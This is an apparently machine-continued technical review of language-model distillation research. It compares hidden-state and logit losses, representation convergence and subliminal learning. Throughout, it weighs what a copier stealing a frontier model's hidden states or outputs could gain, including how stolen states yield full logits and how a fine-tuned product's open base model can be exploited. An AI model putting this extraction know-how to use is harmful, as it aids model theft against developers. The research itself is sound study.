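The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 23 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens. The table gives the student's perplexity divided by the teacher's, so 1 means the student is as good as the teacher. The last column gives fidelity for the next token.

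| Loss | CKA similarity to teacher | Perplexity relative to teacher | Same top token as teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA only | 0.999 | About 3,000,000 | About 0% |
| Logits only | 0.894 | 1.02 | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 92% |

The CKA-only student predicts text much worse than uniform guessing would. Qwen2.5 has 151,936 possible tokens, so giving them all the same probability would result in a perplexity of 151,936. That is about 6,600 times the teacher's perplexity, if the teacher scores about 23 as it did in Han's related runs. The student's perplexity is three million times the teacher's, which means it confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

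The logit-only student makes nearly the same predictions as the teacher, but its hidden states are noticeably different. Other research supports the idea that models can behave alike with different hidden states. Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a linear layer into a trained image classifier and pushed the CKA similarity between the original and altered states below 0.7, with almost no loss of accuracy. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), language models trained to have low CKA similarity still behaved very similarly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar internal states.

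Han repeated the experiment with milder damage, randomising 40% of the middle layers. The CKA loss alone restored similarity to 0.998 but left perplexity at 742 times the teacher's. Adding the logit loss reduced perplexity to 1.01 times the teacher's.

The copy's performance depended heavily on the training text. When Han rebuilt the fully randomised model using text from a single domain, the copy's perplexity on a different domain was about 10,000 times the teacher's. Including text from that domain brought the ratio down to about 1. Someone who wants to copy a teacher's coding ability would therefore have to send it code, whichever signals the teacher returns.

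### Larger models

Han also damaged 40% of the middle layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen, the CKA loss again restored the geometry, to a similarity of about 0.97, but not the predictions. Adding the logit loss while training only the damaged layers reduced the perplexity ratio to 2.3, and training the output matrix as well reduced it to 1.2. With the output matrix trained, Llama's perplexity ratio reached 1.00, but its top token matched its teacher's only 80% of the time.

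These two models use separate matrices for starting vectors and for output, and Han takes the drop from 2.3 to 1.2 as evidence that a separate output matrix has to learn which coordinates to read. That explanation is doubtful because the damage did not change the output matrix. The frozen matrix was still the teacher's own, so it fixed the coordinates as firmly as the shared matrix did in the small model. The drop may instead have occurred because the extra trainable weights helped a short training run.

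### Students narrower than the teacher

Han also tested models whose hidden states differ in width, using Qwen2.5-1.5B (1,536 numbers per state) as the teacher and the 0.5B model as the student. The student again started with randomised middle layers. With logit distillation alone, it came to agree with the teacher on about 98% of top tokens. Aligning the hidden states first, through a learned map, brought no measurable improvement and roughly doubled the training time. When Han gave the hidden-state term more weight, training became unstable and diverged in some runs.

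Even at 98% agreement, the student's own writing drifted away from the teacher's and sometimes fell into repetitive loops. The tests measured agreement by giving the student the correct preceding text at every step. When a student writes freely, each choice becomes part of the input for the next. If mistakes were independent, the student would reproduce a 100-token reply exactly only about 13% of the time. Many different replies are equally good, but a mistake early in a long calculation can ruin the rest. Low perplexity is therefore incomplete evidence that a student has copied a capability such as multi-step reasoning.

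Han's last experiment is closer to ordinary distillation, because the student was an undamaged Qwen2.5-0.5B, which its developers had trained separately from the 1.5B teacher. The student's perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 21.15. After 2,000 training steps, distilling logits had lowered it to 20.77, and distilling both logits and hidden states had lowered it to 20.94. Training the student to match hidden states through a learned map, with no output loss, raised its perplexity above one million in all three runs.

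To check whether a badly trained map was to blame, Han built two tiny transformers of different widths and calculated the best possible linear map at every step. Hidden-state matching alone still failed, and adding it to logit distillation made no difference beyond the noise. This is reasonable evidence against using hidden states as the only signal. The evidence that they add nothing to logits is much weaker, because even the best run with the real models improved perplexity by less than 2%, which left hardly any transfer to speed up.

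### An uneven comparison

In the damaged-model experiments, Han applied the CKA loss only to the hidden states of each passage's last token, but applied the logit loss to every token. When Han tried the logit loss on the last token alone, the divergence on that token fell to 0.03, but perplexity stayed more than 700 times the teacher's, about as bad as the 742 that the CKA loss left after mild damage. Much of the difference between the two losses could therefore come from how many tokens they covered. The similarity of 0.999 may also apply only to last tokens. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with the undamaged student, where Han averaged the hidden-state loss over tokens.

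CKA can also miss a problem because the directions in which hidden states vary most dominate the score, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows. For example, a teacher's hidden states might have two unrelated entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A student that copies the large entry and always sets the small one to zero gets a CKA similarity of 0.99995. If the output weights are (0, 5), the output depends only on the small entry, which the student has lost.

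Han maintains that rotation, not this insensitivity, explains the failures, and cites a second measure that is just as blind to rotation. But the second measure is the squared distance between the two normalised tables of token similarities, K_S and K_T, and it works out to exactly twice the CKA loss:

$$\left\lVert \frac{K_S}{\lVert K_S\rVert} - \frac{K_T}{\lVert K_T\rVert} \right\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\frac{\langle K_S, K_T\rangle}{\lVert K_S\rVert\,\lVert K_T\rVert} = 2\,(1 - \text{CKA})$$

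So it can't serve as an independent check. The cause of the failure matters to anyone copying a model, because a single matrix can undo a rotation but can't restore information missing from the student's states. It would help to separate the two explanations if someone rotated the failed student's final states to fit the teacher's as closely as possible, then checked whether the student's predictions recovered.

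### Using the teacher's own coordinates

Han's case against plain squared error is weaker than the case against CKA. The choice of coordinates is arbitrary, but it is fixed once the teacher is trained, and a student of the same width can learn to use the same coordinates. Squared error unfairly penalises a good student whose states are a rotated version of the teacher's, but a student that brings the error to zero has exactly the teacher's states.

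At the top of the network, this is enough to fix the output. If the student's final normalised state equals the teacher's and both use the output matrix W, their logits are equal too. For a near miss, the error in the logits is

$$z_S - z_T = (h_S - h_T)\,W$$

With the weights (5, 2), a student state of (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0) gives 5.2 instead of 5.

Han trained damaged students with squared error in the teacher's coordinates. After full randomisation, these students reached a CKA similarity of 0.967, compared with 0.994 for students trained on CKA. Squared error was the hidden-state loss most likely to restore the predictions, but Han gives no perplexity for these students, so the runs don't show whether it did.

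In *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), researchers copied Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They randomised the copy's attention layers and kept all the other weights, including the output matrix. One version of this student was trained only to reproduce the outputs of the teacher's blocks, given the teacher's own hidden states as input. It averaged 63.1 on six language tests, compared with 59.9 for a version trained only on the teacher's logits and 64.9 for the teacher. Both versions trained on 5 billion tokens. A student trained first on block outputs and then on logits averaged 64.3.

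The result was different when the researchers replaced attention with Mamba-2, which needs less computation on long texts. Block matching alone averaged 53.3 and logit distillation alone averaged 54.5, but using the first and then the second averaged 62.3, so matching hidden states was far more useful before logit distillation than in place of it.

*Puzzle* (2024) describes a similar case at a much larger scale. Researchers turned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into a 51-billion-parameter model by replacing some of its blocks with ones that need less compute, which they had trained as substitutes. Before the new model was trained as a whole, it scored 78.39 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams, while the original scored 81.66. Training it on another 5 billion tokens raised the score to 79.40 with a hidden-state loss alone, 79.33 with a loss on logits alone and 79.61 with both. The hidden-state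 loss was cosine distance without a learned map, one of the losses Han rules out.

Both projects started from the teacher's weights, so the students represented information in the same coordinates as the teacher. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) does the same. It first matches hidden states while keeping the teacher's embedding and MLP weights frozen, then trains the whole student. An outsider without the weights would have to train the student to use those coordinates from scratch.

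### Image classifiers trained without logit losses

Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Han's. They split each student into a backbone, which learned only from the teacher's hidden states, and a classifier on top, which learned only from the correct labels. The classifier's training signal did not reach the backbone, so neither the labels nor the teacher's logits influenced it. Across three datasets of small images and four teacher–student pairs, this method improved accuracy by up to 15% over standard distillation methods. For the three pairs without transformers, they also gave the competing methods nearly five times as much training, and none matched its accuracy.

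The method depends on copying suitable layers. When students copied the last layer of each stage of the network, which is the usual choice, 6 of 12 failed to learn. Cooper and colleagues instead chose layers using a score that rewards clear separation between classes, variety within each class and states that are no longer than necessary. All the students trained on those layers learned, though the usual choice did better in two cases.

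One proposed explanation for the gains is that logits have too few dimensions to convey everything in the teacher's hidden states. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, where a teacher outputs 10 logits per image. It is less convincing for language models, since Qwen2.5 outputs 151,936 logits per token. Even among the image models, the relative advantage was smaller for the one pair of transformers.

The two sets of results are compatible because the image classifier learned to make predictions from whatever states the backbone produced, while nothing trained Han's hidden-only students to turn their new states into good predictions. Someone who has a teacher's hidden states and text, but not its logits, could adapt the image method by training the student's lower layers on the states and its top on the text.

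## How alike separately trained models are, and what it costs to align them

Suppose a student model and its teacher read the same sentence. One can split the teacher's hidden state for a token into a part that a linear map can calculate from the student's own hidden state, and a remainder r:

$$h_T = h_S W + r$$

The mapped part contains nothing new, because the student already has that information in other coordinates. Most of what the student could learn from the teacher's state is in r. If separately trained models end up with similar hidden states, r is small, so a copier can align the two models with little compute but gains little by doing so. If their hidden states end up very different, the student can learn more but needs more training to do so.

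### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks improve, even when their architectures, training data and tasks differ, and expect them to converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The photographs and text that models learn from correspond to those shadows.

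They offer three reasons for this. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer ways of representing its inputs work for all of them. Bigger models are more likely to find the best of these. Training also favours simple solutions, which makes unusual ones less likely.

Because two models' hidden states have no shared coordinates, Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and got one vector per item from each. The score for models A and B is

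$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where N(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i. With 1,024 items and k = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the scores only reached 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, so part of the gap probably comes from details in the picture that its caption leaves out. Two language models trained on similar text don't have this mismatch in their data, so I expect them to be more alike than a language model and a vision model.

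Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had similar neighbours, while the weak models differed more from one another. A copier's student usually starts out much weaker than the teacher, so the similarity between two strong models may overstate how alike the student and teacher are.

### Corrections to the measurements

Some of the apparent convergence came from the measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider and deeper models get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. For two sets of independent random vectors with d numbers each, compared on n inputs, the usual form of CKA averages about d/(n + d). With 4,096 numbers and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. Depth raises scores because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers from the two models, and more pairs make a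 high score by chance more likely. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 such pairs.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to pair each picture with the wrong caption. They repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, on many such shuffles and set the zero point at the score that only 5% of these runs exceeded. If that score is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.25.

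They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbour overlap's correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the last part. CKA compares the whole arrangement and also depends on distances, so either could explain its failure. The paper introduces a measure that compares the whole arrangement but leaves out distances. It joins all of a model's items into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction, this overlap also grew with model size.

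They then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the models:

| Weight of a shared pair | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.39 if the distances differ by 10% | 39% | 35% |
| 0.37 if the distances differ by 1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The growth with model size also faded, which is more telling than the lower scores because a stricter test always lowers scores. You and colleagues conclude that models agree much more on which things are related than on exactly how far apart they are. None of these scores measures r directly. A linear map can stretch some directions more than others, which would correct some disagreements about distance but not all.

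Two philosophical papers criticise the hypothesis itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that a correlation between two models' vectors doesn't show that the vectors represent the same things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing partly that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. Neither objection matters for copying, which depends only on whether a map between the models works.

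### Stitching one model to another

Model stitching tests this more directly. A researcher runs an input through the lower layers of one model, converts the resulting hidden states with a small trained map, and feeds them into the upper layers of another. If the combined model performs well, the second model can use the first one's states.

Huh and colleagues review several such experiments. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together two image classifiers, one trained to recognise objects and the other places, and the combined model still worked well. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map, and the pair could caption pictures and answer questions about them. Stitching keeps the upper layers of a model that already works, whereas a copier without the weights has to train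 those layers. Han found that transplanting modules between models required the two models' states to vary in overlapping directions where they joined, but even that did not guarantee success.

Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models give identical logits on every input, a single invertible linear map converts one model's final hidden states to the other's. The final states must have the same width, and the states and output matrices must use all the available dimensions. Under these conditions, a student that matched its teacher's logits perfectly would have r = 0 at the last layer, even if it was never trained on the teacher's hidden states. Near-identical logits give an approximate map, whose accuracy depends on the output matrix. A small KL divergence is a weaker condition than near-identical logits, because it gives little weight to the logits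 of very unlikely tokens. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, so any extra benefit of hidden states over full logits must come from those layers.

### Translating embeddings without paired data

All these maps need pairs, meaning states from both models for the same input. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that doesn't need them. It translates one text encoder's embeddings into another's, although the two sets of embeddings come from different texts.

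Small networks convert each encoder's vectors to and from a shared format. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, which pushes the translations to resemble the target encoder's real embeddings. With this training alone, the system could still turn a text about cats into a plausible embedding of a text about tax. Three further losses therefore penalize changes to a vector after conversion to the shared format and back, changes after translation to the other encoder and back, and changes in the similarities between vectors after translation.

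Jha and colleagues translated vectors from an encoder called GTE into the space of another called GTR, using a million embeddings from each. In 91% of cases, the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector was the real GTR embedding of the same text. Without translation, the figure was zero. With only 50,000 GTE embeddings it was still 81%, but with 10,000 it fell to 1%.

The average cosine similarity between translated and real vectors was 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. The translated vectors were usually close to the real ones but often not an exact match, as You and colleagues' results would suggest. The translator did worse on unfamiliar material such as medical records, where the share of correct matches between these two encoders fell to 12%. For translation to and from CLIP, an encoder for both text and images, the share ranged from almost zero to 72%. Training was unstable,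 so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

A copier with a teacher's hidden states would usually also have the text that produced them, and so could align the two models using pairs of vectors from the same text. vec2vec is more useful to someone who has stolen vectors without the text. It also works with one vector per text, and these results don't show that it would work for the states of individual tokens deep inside a chat model.

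### Probes that still work after distillation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's hidden states. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model, both trained from the same base. DeepSeek had distilled the reasoning models from R1 using 800,000 text samples.

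The test prompts came in contrasting groups, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". In the later models, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. After a 30-degree rotation, 87% of the gap between the two groups remains along the old direction. In the distilled models, somewhat more of the gap remained than rotation alone would predict.

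The distilled models learned to reason by training on R1's text, but their internals stayed similar enough to their base models' that a probe trained on the base still worked. This suggests that a student can gain a teacher's abilities without adopting its internal coordinates, although the probe tested only one property and Tsatsos did not compare the students with R1.

Transfer between unrelated base models is less reliable. Tsatsos cites earlier work on backdoored models, in which a detector worked across models with the same base but not across models with different bases. Lee and Kondor did move safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples for Mistral, but their method aligns only the directions that a chosen set of probes can read, which is much less than the whole hidden state.

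### What a linear map costs

Take a student whose hidden states have 1,152 numbers and a teacher whose states have 2,560. The matrix W then has 1,152 × 2,560 entries, about 2.9 million. That may sound like a lot to estimate, but each token supplies 2,560 equations, one for every number in the teacher's state:

$$\frac{1{,}152 \times 2{,}560}{2{,}560} = 1{,}152$$

If r were zero, 1,152 tokens (about two pages of text) would determine the map exactly, as long as the student's states for them were linearly independent.

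Since r is not zero, a copier needs more tokens. If the data are independent and normally distributed, a map fitted to 11,520 tokens has an expected squared error about 11% higher than the best possible linear map. With 115,200 tokens, the excess is about 1%. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real numbers are higher, but a laptop could still solve for the map in minutes. The two projects described earlier that rebuilt language models from their teachers' weights each used 5 billion tokens, over 40,000 times the larger of these two counts.

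More data cannot remove all of the map's error. The map turns 1,152 numbers into 2,560, so its outputs span at most 1,152 of the teacher's 2,560 dimensions. If the teacher's states varied equally in every direction, the map would miss at least 55% of the variance. Real states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the map probably misses less than that.

A linear map also can't do a nonlinear calculation that the student has not done. Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1, chosen independently at random. The student's state holds (a, b), and the teacher's holds (a, b, ab). The map copies a and b perfectly, but the product is uncorrelated with both, so the best linear prediction of it is always zero. To match the teacher, the student has to learn to compute the product itself.

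That kind of learning can take a lot of training even when the function is small. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 35 billion parameters to predict the outputs of a random network with 420. The model needed five passes through 50,000 examples to explain 92% of the variance. The linear map has about 7,000 times as many parameters as that network, but ordinary linear algebra finds them directly. Alignment was also the easier part with Han's damaged models, which had nearly perfect CKA scores but useless predictions.

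### When student and teacher start from the same model

If the student starts from the same base model as the teacher, however, their coordinates already agree. For example, GTE, E5 and Stella, which are among Jha and colleagues' encoders, all build on BERT. A text's raw vector from one can be matched to the same text's vector from another at least 99% of the time, with no translation.

A student that shares a base model with its teacher can even pick up things that the training text doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up, in which a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continues number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on the numbers may start to name cats as its favourite animal.

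Their theoretical explanation relies on the shared start. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the love of cats. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of training on the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

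$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step can't point away from the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to cats. The argument doesn't hold for a different base model, because most of the difference in outputs then has nothing to do with Δ.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The Qwen2.5-7B student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this difference to model-specific parts of the trait's direction in the hidden states.

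*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small Pythia models with 160 million parameters to separate the effect of the random starting weights from that of the order of the training data. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control student, and how much stronger it typically was in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
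| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The student therefore doesn't have to start from the same model as the teacher, but doing so makes a large difference when it sees only sampled numbers. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage to starting from the same model when students trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Much of the preference is then transmitted through the probabilities of animal names, which the sampled numbers don't include, so someone with the full logits has less need for a shared base model.

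Subliminal learning can transfer abilities as well as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The random-network task transferred only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for its top 32 tokens; training on sampled text failed.

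An outsider copying a closed frontier model usually can't start from its base, and so gets little of this benefit. But many companies sell products built by fine-tuning open-weight models. Someone who works out which model a product was built on can download the same base, which makes both the product's text output and any leaked hidden states more useful.

### Pairs that nobody has tested

The evidence is weakest for the case most relevant to theft, in which a closed frontier model is copied into a smaller student with a different tokenizer and architecture. The studies of convergence avoid the tokenizer problem by using one vector for a whole caption or picture. Two models could produce closely matching vectors and still distribute information differently among the tokens. They may also do similar work at different depths. If the closed model sends each token through only some of its weights,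 it may do some of that work in parts of the network that have no counterpart in the student.

Measured similarity also depends on the inputs. Similarity on Wikipedia captions mostly reflects common knowledge that both models have learned. A copier wants the abilities that make the frontier model better, such as working through a long proof or repairing a large program, and r could be much larger on those tasks than on captions. To find out, someone with access to both models would have to fit a map on ordinary text and measure its error on tasks that only the frontier model can do.

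## Whether hidden-state losses beat logits in large language models

A frontier model's hidden states may contain a lot that a student's lack, but this matters to a copier only if adding a hidden-state loss produces a better student than training on logits alone. Logits are already a rich training signal. Several research groups have trained language models with and without the hidden-state loss, and their results disagree.

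### The Google DeepMind study

Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) made the most careful comparison, in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (listed by the machine-learning conference ICML as *A Compute-Matched Study of Hidden Layer Distillation for LLM Pre-Training*). They trained their own teacher, a 3.4-billion-parameter model with the design of Google's open Gemma 3, on 106 billion tokens of C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained a 123-million-parameter student on up to 108 billion tokens and a 735-million-parameter student on up to 168 billion, both from random weights.

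To save storage, the data kept from the teacher for each token was limited to its 128 highest logits, out of 32,000, and the hidden state at the middle of its 34 layers.

They tested two ways of using that hidden state. The two-phase method, which follows FitNets, used the first 1 to 5% of the student's compute for the hint. The combined method kept the hidden-state loss throughout training, with a small weight. Both used normalised states and a learned map. Every student of a given size had the same compute budget, so methods that used more compute per token trained on fewer tokens.

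One comparison gave every method the same settings, across 12 combinations of learning rate, temperature and weight on the logits. The other compared each method's best run. The table shows the best runs, measured by log-perplexity (the average loss per token) on C4 text held back from training.

| Training signal | 123M student | 735M student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, no teacher | 3.063 | 2.639 |
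| Logits | 3.005 | 2.609 |
| Logits and hidden states combined | 3.005 | 2.608 |
| Hints first, then logits | 3.000 | 2.607 |

The teacher's loss was 2.397. For the small student, training on logits lowered the loss by 0.058, and adding hints lowered it by another 0.005. Perplexity fell from 21.4 to 20.2 with logits, and to 20.1 with hints added.

With the same settings, the two-phase method looks more consistent. Across both student sizes, its loss was lower than logit distillation's in 44 of 48 comparisons, equal in three and 0.001 higher in one. But the gain depended on how well the student was learning. At the lowest learning rate, where all the students did badly, hints lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.023. At the highest learning rate, which produced the best students, the effect ranged from a 0.007 decrease to the single 0.001 increase. Guigon and colleagues suggest that hints give the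 student a better start without changing what it can eventually learn.

The small improvement in C4 loss did not carry over to other tests. On five tests of common sense, science questions and word prediction, the best two-phase run made more errors than the best logit run on four of the five with the small student and three of the five with the large one. The combined method had similarly mixed results. Each setting had only one run, so differences this small could easily be chance.

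This is good evidence that one middle-layer hint adds very little for small students with plenty of data. It is weaker evidence about using several layers at once or other losses. Guigon and colleagues think a better method might get more out of the hidden states.

### What the missing logits may be worth

Keeping only 128 of 32,000 logits may also have weakened the baseline. Software usually drops the other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose it keeps two tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.1. Both pairs rescale to two thirds and one third, so the loss is zero, even though the student puts 70% of its probability on the dropped tokens and the teacher only 10%.

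Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that this loss never pushes the total probability of the dropped tokens back towards the teacher's. They also measured how many logits are needed to work out all the others, and found that it takes one more than the number of entries in the teacher's hidden state. For a teacher as wide as the DeepMind one, that is 2,561 logits, 20 times as many as the study kept.

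Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, found little difference between cut-offs. Khanbayov and Kurban cite work by Busbridge and colleagues in which keeping only 128 logits raises log-perplexity by 0.11, about 20 times the gain from hints. The DeepMind students also trained on the actual next token, which should have corrected part of the problem. Still, full logits could plausibly have helped them more than the hints did.

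Someone who steals the final normalised hidden states and has the output matrix can compute the full logits. The stolen states are therefore useful even if no hidden-state loss ever beats a logit loss. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, the Chinese company DeepSeek stores its teacher models' last-layer states so that it can compute logits from them.

### Papers that report gains

Feature dynamics distillation, DistillLens and MTA all appear to beat logits by a clear margin. Their losses compare lens readings or the distances between words and phrases. Their experiments look very different from DeepMind's. The students are existing pretrained models that learn to follow instructions from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with answers. Gong and colleagues trained on 14,000 of them, making 20 passes through the data for the smallest student and 10 for the LLaMA students.

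The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, though not necessarily consecutively, in both the student's answer and a reference answer. The baseline is the best output-only method in each paper's main comparison. The averages cover five tests for the first two methods and four for MTA, so they are not comparable across methods.

| Method | Teacher | Student | Best output-only baseline | With internal signals | Margin |
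| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature dynamics | GPT-2 1.5B | 0.1B | 20.60 | 22.16 | 1.56 |
| Feature dynamics | LLaMA2 13B | 1B | 26.45 | 27.95 | 1.50 |
| Feature dynamics | OpenLLaMA2 7B | 3B | 28.25 | 29.82 | 1.57 |
| Feature dynamics | LLaMA2 13B | 7B | 29.82 | 32.09 | 2.27 |
| DistillLens | GPT-2 1.5B | 120M | 17.64 | 21.12 | 3.48 |
| DistillLens | GPT-2 1.5B | 340M | 21.04 | 23.72 | 2.68 |
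| DistillLens | Llama 7B | 1.1B | 24.56 | 25.48 | 0.92 |
| MTA | GPT-2 1.5B | 120M | 20.21 | 21.45 | 1.24 |
| MTA | Qwen1.5 1.8B | 0.5B | 23.39 | 24.73 | 1.34 |
| MTA | OPT 6.7B | 1.3B | 22.98 | 23.97 | 0.99 |

These margins are hard to interpret. The 7B student in the fourth row scored almost four points higher than its 13B teacher, so ROUGE-L on these tests is at best a loose measure of ability. However, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also preferred that student's answers to those of the best baseline, which is some evidence that the student's advantage over that baseline is real.

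Much of the improvement also comes from one or two tests. When Pham and colleagues added MTA to the best baseline for the GPT-2 student, the student's score on Super-Natural Instructions, a set of varied language tasks, rose from 25.28 to 29.18. Its scores on the other three tests rose by 0.8 or less.

Kovalev and Tikhomirov (2025), in *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models*, removed two of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B and tried 17 losses for recovering the lost performance. Removing the layers lowered the model's average score on seven tests from 0.636 to 0.608. The best combination of logits and hidden states raised it to 0.626, compared with 0.625 for hidden states alone and 0.624 for the best output-only loss.

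The best of the 17 results led by only 0.002, which could easily be luck. The researchers then used the combined loss to cut the model down to 28 layers, where it scored 0.574, but they ran no output-only version at that size. The paper is good evidence that retraining after each cut helps, but very weak evidence about hidden states.

### Nvidia's choice of logits

In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters to make the Minitron family. They compared several losses in short retraining runs, typically of about 1.8 billion tokens. When they included hidden states, they used a learned map and kept adjusting the weight on the hidden-state loss so that it counted as much as the logit loss.

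They settled on using logits alone when the student keeps most of the teacher's layers. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the recipe to a Polish model, describes their result as showing that logits are sufficient "when depth reduction is moderate". Hidden states may still help a much shallower student, which has to do the same work with fewer layers.

Nvidia's later work has mostly kept logit-only training without testing it again. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) lists it as a best practice. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter teacher and again trained only on the final logits, partly because this is simpler. Nvidia's repeated use of the method therefore shouldn't be counted as several independent findings against hidden-state losses.

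### Why the results disagree

Guigon and colleagues offer several explanations for the gains in earlier papers, including that researchers gave each method the same number of tokens and ignored the extra compute that hidden-state losses need. In Guigon and colleagues' own experiment, the combined method needed only 2.7% more compute per token because they had already stored the teacher's signals.

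Other methods need more compute. Pham and colleagues report that adding MTA to DistiLLM, an output-only method that trains partly on text the student generates, raised the time per step from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds. To check whether the extra compute explained the gain, they trained plain DistiLLM for 15 passes through the data instead of five. Its score rose from 20.21 to 20.26, while five passes with MTA gave 21.45. So extra compute doesn't explain this result, but the longer runs reused the same small dataset. The baseline might have done better if the extra compute had gone into fresh text, as it would in the DeepMind study.

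Weak baselines are a more convincing explanation. In the paper by Gong and colleagues, ordinary logit distillation scored 25.93 with the 7B student, worse than the 26.81 from training on the reference answers without a teacher. With the smallest student, it scored 16.80 in the main comparison but 19.28 in a later test of the method's components. Using the second figure reduces the method's improvement over logit distillation from 5.4 points to 2.9.

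DistiLLM is a stronger baseline, but the lead over it hasn't held up in other groups' papers. All three groups report scores for feature dynamics distillation and DistiLLM with the smallest GPT-2 student, and they have four tests in common. Averaging over those four gives:

| Scores reported by | Feature dynamics distillation | DistiLLM | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gong and colleagues | 20.44 | 19.15 | +1.29 |
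| Pham and colleagues | 19.48 | 20.21 | −0.73 |
| Dhakal and colleagues | 16.93 | 17.40 | −0.47 |

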